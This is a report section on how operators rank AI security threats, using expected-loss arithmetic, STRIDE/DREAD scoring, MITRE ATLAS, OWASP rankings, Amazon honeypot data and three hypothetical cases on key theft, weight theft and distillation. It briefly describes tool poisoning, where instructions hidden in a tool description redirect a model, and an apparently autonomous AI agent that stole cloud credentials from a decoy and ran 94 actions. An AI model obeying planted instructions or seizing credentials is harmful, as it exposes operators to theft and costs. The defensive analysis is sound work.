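A thief could copy the 16-gigabyte file out in about two minutes, so the insurer has to concentrate on limiting who can read it. It can keep the weights in encrypted, private storage that only the serving machine's account can open, set an alert for any other attempt to read them, and delete checkpoints it no longer needs. Removing names and policy numbers from the claim files before training would reduce what a thief could recover if those measures failed.

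## How operators decide which threats matter most

The insurer now has provider keys, a gateway, a model server and a fine-tuned model to protect, and it can't afford to guard all of them equally well. It can start by listing what it could lose and the routes an attacker could take. For each route, it estimates how often an attack would succeed and what one would cost, subtracts whatever its existing controls prevent, and compares the results. The usual measure is

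expected annual loss = successful attacks per year × loss per attack

Suppose the insurer expects thieves to misuse one of its keys once every five years, and takes the $135,000 weekend bill worked out earlier as the typical loss. The expected annual loss is 0.2 × $135,000, or $27,000. A spending cap of $500 a day would reduce the weekend's bill to $2,000 and the expected annual loss to $400. The cap would therefore save an expected $26,600 a year, minus whatever the insurer loses when the cap interrupts its own service.

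Some teams rank threats by scores instead of money. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies two common methods, STRIDE and DREAD, to systems that connect models to outside tools. STRIDE is a checklist of ways someone could attack each component: impersonating a user, altering data, denying having done something, reading secrets, stopping the service or gaining extra rights. DREAD then scores each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The study found 57 threats. Tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, scored 46.5 out of 50.

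STRIDE helps a team avoid overlooking a threat, but DREAD's totals can mislead. A leaked key might score 4 each for damage and affected users and 9 each for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability, for a total of 35. Theft of a leading model's weights might score 10 each for the first two but only 2 each for the other three, for a total of 26. Each score is capped at 10, so the scores can't show that one loss is 100,000 times as large as the other.

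### Why averages mislead for rare events

Expected annual loss reflects such differences, but it can give a rare disaster the same value as a regular expense. A developer with a 0.5% chance each year of a theft that costs $10 billion has an expected annual loss of $50 million. A developer that loses $50 million to fraud every year has the same expected loss, but it can cover that from revenue and improve its defences as it learns. The theft probably would not happen in any given decade, but if it did, the developer could not make the stolen information secret again.

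The 0.5% is also a guess. Suppose five developers have each gone four years without a known theft, making 20 developer-years in all. If the true risk were 14% a year, the chance of such a clean record would still be about one in 20:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore fits any risk from almost zero to about 14%, and any expected loss from almost zero to $1.4 billion a year. Even this range assumes that somebody would have noticed every theft.

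Small operators have a similar problem. If a firm with $100,000 in the bank ran the gateway described earlier, with its 2% annual chance of a $200,000 loss, it would have an 18% chance of going out of business within ten years. An operator should therefore also record the worst loss each threat could plausibly cause, and whether it could recover. If it couldn't, it should decide what chance of that loss it will accept before comparing average losses.

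The operator's estimate may leave out some of the harm. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, for example, the hospitals suffer most of the damage.

### What ATLAS and the OWASP list contribute

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods involving AI systems. Elzer and colleagues list 16 of these goals, which ATLAS calls tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. An operator can use them to trace an attack. A thief who copies a cloud credential has reached Credential Access, a successful test call is AI Model Access, and the growing bill is Impact. Stealing model weights would also require Collection and Exfiltration. If the operator can't detect either, it has found a gap. ATLAS has no estimates of how often each method succeeds or what it costs, so operators can't use it to rank the gaps.

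The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, publishes a Top 10 ranking of risks for applications that use language models. The ranking has changed considerably since 2023.

| Edition | Stealing or copying a model | Running up use and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Model Theft, 10th | Model Denial of Service, 4th |
| 2025 | Copying through answers included in Unbounded Consumption, 10th | Unbounded Consumption, 10th |
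| 2026 | No entry of its own | Unbounded Consumption, 6th |

In the first edition, OWASP (2023) defined model theft as accessing proprietary models without authorisation, or copying or removing them. The examples in *LLM10* included a break-in at a model repository, a leak by a disgruntled employee and the use of a model's answers to train another model.

In 2025 OWASP dropped its model theft entry and moved copying a model through its answers into a new one, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. OWASP reasoned that attackers who disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone a model's behaviour all exploit an application that allows too many queries. This grouping makes sense for an application developer, who can hinder all three with the same limits. The new entry also recommends restricting the log-probabilities and logit bias that Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's last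 layer.

Theft from storage doesn't fit the new category, because it doesn't require sending any queries. OWASP still recommended access controls for model repositories, but its examples no longer included a break-in or an insider's leak.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, more than any other entry. OWASP now emphasises attacks that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot, including those that use stolen credentials. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the recommended controls: token-based limits, firm spending caps, and circuit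 breakers that stop an agent from looping.

The higher ranking is a good reason for application developers to take costs more seriously. Model theft's disappearance from the list is much weaker evidence that weights are safe, because most of the list's readers use models whose weights they don't hold or could download for free. The incident data would probably miss many thefts too, since vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, and an employee can copy a file without exploiting one.

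OWASP ranked prompt injection (tricking a model into following an attacker's instructions) first in its top ten, although incident counts alone would have left it off the list. OWASP argued that heavy investment in defences had kept the number of incidents down. The same could be true of weight theft. But that argument could be made about any threat with few incidents, so it needs support from other evidence, such as tests of the defences.

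Operators with valuable weights can use another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* still treats theft of a running model's parameters as a separate threat. It also warns that a thief can use the copy to prepare attacks on the original without being rate-limited or monitored.

### Threat models for different deployments

A firm that rents a model needs a different threat ranking from a company that built one, so Moia and colleagues describe separate scenarios in their review. They distinguish six uses: foundation models, fine-tuned models, systems that look up documents before answering, chatbots, integrated applications and agents. They also consider design choices, including where the model is located, who shares it, what the system can access, where prompts and training data come from, whether the model keeps learning, and what outside software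 it depends on.

They give each threat a severity level and identify the scenarios it applies to. The table applies four of their design choices to three hypothetical operators.

| Design choice | Small firm using an API | University running open-weight models | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The provider's machines | Its own GPU servers | Its own and rented data centres |
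| Who shares the system | The provider's other customers | Students and staff in many departments | Millions of customers |
| What the system can access | A database of orders | Research files and the campus network | Internal code and research systems |
| What it depends on | The provider and a few software packages | Ollama, vLLM and their packages | Its own serving software and many suppliers |

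The firm can exclude weight theft from its threat model, while the university has to add flaws in serving software. The frontier developer faces nearly every threat in this report, including theft by foreign states.

Severity levels don't supply the frequencies that the loss formula needs. A review of research papers can't supply them either, because researchers mostly publish new attacks rather than old ones such as using a leaked key.

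### What the published frequencies measure

Ideally, an operator would know how many similar organisations suffer a given attack each year. Honeypots count attempts, including many that would fail against a well-maintained server, and a few busy machines can distort the total, as one did with the Danish honeypots. hrbrmstr considers ordinary background noise increasingly worthless.

Incident responders investigate real losses, but mainly at organisations that noticed an attack and could pay for help. Google's figure of up to $1 million per victim helps operators estimate the size of a bad loss, but not how often one occurs. Internet scans count exposed servers, but don't show how many of those servers attackers have harmed.

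An operator can get further by breaking the frequency into parts:

thefts per year = working keys leaked per year × chance that a thief finds and uses each one

The Stony Brook experiment suggests that a thief will almost certainly test an AWS key left in a new public image on Docker Hub. The insurer can estimate how often it leaks keys from its own scanners' past findings. If they found one working key in two years, 0.5 a year is a better starting point than any figure in a vendor's report, though it may be too low because scanners miss some leaks.

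Many publishers of these figures also sell defences. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI, and published comments on the list from executives at several security companies. The list's founder is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Such companies have a reason to make threats look urgent, but they also have the sensors and customers needed to study them. Their observations are generally more reliable than their advice on what to buy. METR had less reason to exaggerate when it reported that it had overlooked the theft of its own key for three weeks.

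### Testing Amazon's 800% figure

On 3 December 2026, Amazon published a year of findings from MadPot, its network of decoys. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third. That is an increase of roughly 800%, compared with about 80% for all other technologies.

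Some of the increase may come from Amazon's expansion of MadPot. MadPot recorded more than 100 million interactions a day in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. The figure was 750 million in CRN's *Amazon Security Chief On Stopping 2.7 Trillion EC2 Attacks* and is now nearly 2 billion. Moses described one expansion that added hundreds of new detections and imitation services. More decoys and better detection would raise the totals even if attackers did nothing new.

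Comparing AI systems with the other technologies removes any growth that affected all the decoys equally:

9.1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 5

Attempts on AI systems therefore rose about fivefold relative to other attempts. If Amazon also doubled the share of its decoys that imitate AI software, the remaining increase would be about 2.5-fold. An operator would learn more from the number of attempts per AI decoy, which the quarterly totals don't include.

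The number of known flaws also matters. Nearly half of the AI exploits that Amazon saw in 2026 targeted flaws first disclosed that year, so attackers had more flaws to try in the third quarter than in the first. An operator who patches quickly is vulnerable to few of these attempts, even when many arrive.

Amazon's figures for speed are better evidence of a real increase, because they don't depend directly on the number of decoys. The median time before an AI exploit reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. If attempts arrive at random and at a steady rate, that drop means each decoy received attempts about 11 times as often. Better detection could still account for part of the increase. The fastest contact, after 87 seconds, is less remarkable, since Moses had earlier reported that scanners typically found an ordinary decoy within about 90 seconds.

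Attacks aimed specifically at AI seem to have still been uncommon in the spring. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 72-hour experiment, published in May, that found organised scanning and credential theft but little sign of widespread AI-specific exploitation. A single three-day experiment can't contradict Amazon's third-quarter total, but it suggests that the surge was recent or uneven.

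For an operator, the effect depends on how long a server is exposed. Suppose someone opens a test server to the internet for four hours. With the same assumption of random arrivals, the chance that an AI exploit reaches it would be

1 − 2^(−4 ÷ 19.5) ≈ 13%

at the 2024 speed, and about 79% at the 2026 speed. A brief mistake that usually went unpunished in 2024 would now usually attract an attempt. The attempt would still fail if the server didn't have the flaw. A server left open for a month would have received attempts in either year, and one that strangers can't reach would have received none.

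Amazon also described an intruder that read the list of tools on a decoy and chose one that returned cloud credentials within 348 milliseconds. It tested the credentials within ten seconds, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including a request for a Bedrock API key. Amazon had moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Amazon acknowledged a carefully written script could be as fast. One intrusion doesn't show how common such attacks are, but it is another reason to automate key revocation.

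Amazon's 800% increase is reasonable evidence that more attackers are trying to exploit AI systems, or that attackers are trying more often, but it does not justify multiplying every estimate of loss by nine.

### Case 1: a small firm that pays for an API

The inputs in these three cases are hypothetical. The first firm has a dozen staff, a customer-service chatbot and one API key without a spending cap.

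| Threat | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller uses the firm's stolen key | 0.1 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Malicious package steals customer records | 0.01 | $150,000 | $1,500 |
| Freeloaders use the chatbot | 2 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Theft of weights | None to steal | $0 | $0 |

Key theft ranks first as long as each theft costs more than $15,000, because 0.1 × $15,000 equals the $1,500 expected loss from the malicious package. If the firm capped spending at $300 a day and noticed a theft before a fourth day's allowance began, it would lose at most $900, and the expected annual loss would fall to $90. Key theft would then rank below the malicious package and the freeloaders.

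The firm should therefore set the cap first, since it takes minutes and saves nearly $4,000 a year on these figures. Next, it should give each application its own restricted key, stored outside the code. It should then pin its software packages to specific versions and delay routine updates by a day or so. The malicious package has a modest expected loss, but a $150,000 loss could close the firm. Limits on the length and number of chatbot messages can come later.

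### Case 2: a university that runs open-weight models

The university has several GPU servers, which researchers sometimes expose without telling the IT department. Some of the servers hold confidential research files, and one runs a model that a medical team fine-tuned on patient records.

| Threat | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder exploits a software flaw and copies research files | 0.05 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
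| Thief uses cloud credentials found on a server | 0.15 | $60,000 | $9,000 |
| Strangers run models on an open server | 3 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Thief copies the medical team's model | 0.005 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Thief copies an unmodified open-weight model | Any number | $0 | $0 |

The first estimate of frequency is very uncertain, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. The intruder ranks first as long as the chance of a successful attack is above 2.25% a year. Raising the 5% estimate ninefold because of Amazon's figure would increase the expected loss to $180,000 and leave the order unchanged.

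Changing what the servers hold affects the order more. If the university moved its confidential files elsewhere and reduced the loss from an intrusion to $50,000, the expected loss would fall to $2,500. Intrusion would drop to fourth, and stolen cloud credentials would become the most expensive threat.

The university should first pay for a rule at the edge of the campus network that blocks outside connections to model servers, with a login proxy for users who need access. If this cost $8,000 a year and prevented 80% of intrusions and unauthorised use, it would save 0.8 × $26,000, or $20,800. The IT department should also scan the university's own addresses every week, because the rule may not cover unregistered servers.

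The next priority is limiting what the servers' cloud credentials can do. If this cost $2,000 and reduced those losses by three-quarters, it would save $6,750 on its own. The two savings overlap, since an intruder who can't reach a server can't steal its credentials. The medical team's model needs private storage and a short list of people who can read it, even though its expected loss is the smallest above zero, because nobody can make patient records secret again after a leak.

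### Case 3: a frontier developer

The developer sells access to a leading model and has a better one that it uses only internally.

| Threat | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals distil the model | 4 campaigns | $25 million | $100 million |
| Foreign state steals the best weights | 0.005 | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Fraudsters abuse trials and stolen accounts | 500,000 accounts | $40 | $20 million |
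| Intruder copies customers' prompts | 0.02 | $500 million | $10 million |

This ranking depends heavily on the 0.5% chance of weight theft. Above 1%, weight theft ranks first. Below 0.2% it ranks behind account fraud, and below 0.1% it ranks last. All these values are well within the range that a 20-year record with no thefts would allow, so the calculation can't settle the ranking.

A developer can choose which attackers it wants to withstand, as in RAND's security levels, and then check its defences for gaps. It should first reduce the number of people and programs that can copy the weights, including from backups and researchers' working copies, and then limit outgoing data from research clusters. To make distillation harder, it should withhold the model's detailed reasoning and look for linked accounts. Caps on trial accounts and customers' keys cost little by comparison, and they also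 protect customers from being billed for unauthorised use.

### Common key theft or rare weight theft first?

One reason to put credential abuse first is that it is already causing losses. Faisal reports that Amazon concluded attackers still rely on exposed credentials, badly configured services and excessive permissions. Operators can reduce these weaknesses cheaply and measure the results, for example by counting leaked keys or timing how quickly staff revoke them. This work also protects model weights, because a spy may steal an engineer's login instead of inventing a new attack.

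The best argument for putting weight theft first is that a developer can't wait for evidence of the threat before preparing for it. Replacing a stolen key takes minutes, but preparing a research organisation to withstand a foreign state may take years, and the developer can't recall weights stolen in the meantime. Many victims of a stolen model would also have had no say in how well the developer protected it, and an average based only on the developer's losses would leave them out.

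Much of the disagreement is about how long a stolen model stays valuable. If free models catch up within four months, the thief's advantage is brief and the $10 billion in the example is probably too high. At $1 billion, the expected loss would be $5 million, the lowest of the four. But a state that stole an unreleased model able to automate AI research could use it to build better ones, so its advantage might last much longer than four months.

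The small firm and the university have no leading model to steal, so credential abuse deserves more of their attention. A frontier developer should fix its common credential problems first because that is quick and closes one route to the weights. It should then spend more on protecting the weights than on preventing account fraud, even if no theft of weights has ever been discovered. To check whether the protection works, it can hire outside testers to try to steal the weights and record how far they get.
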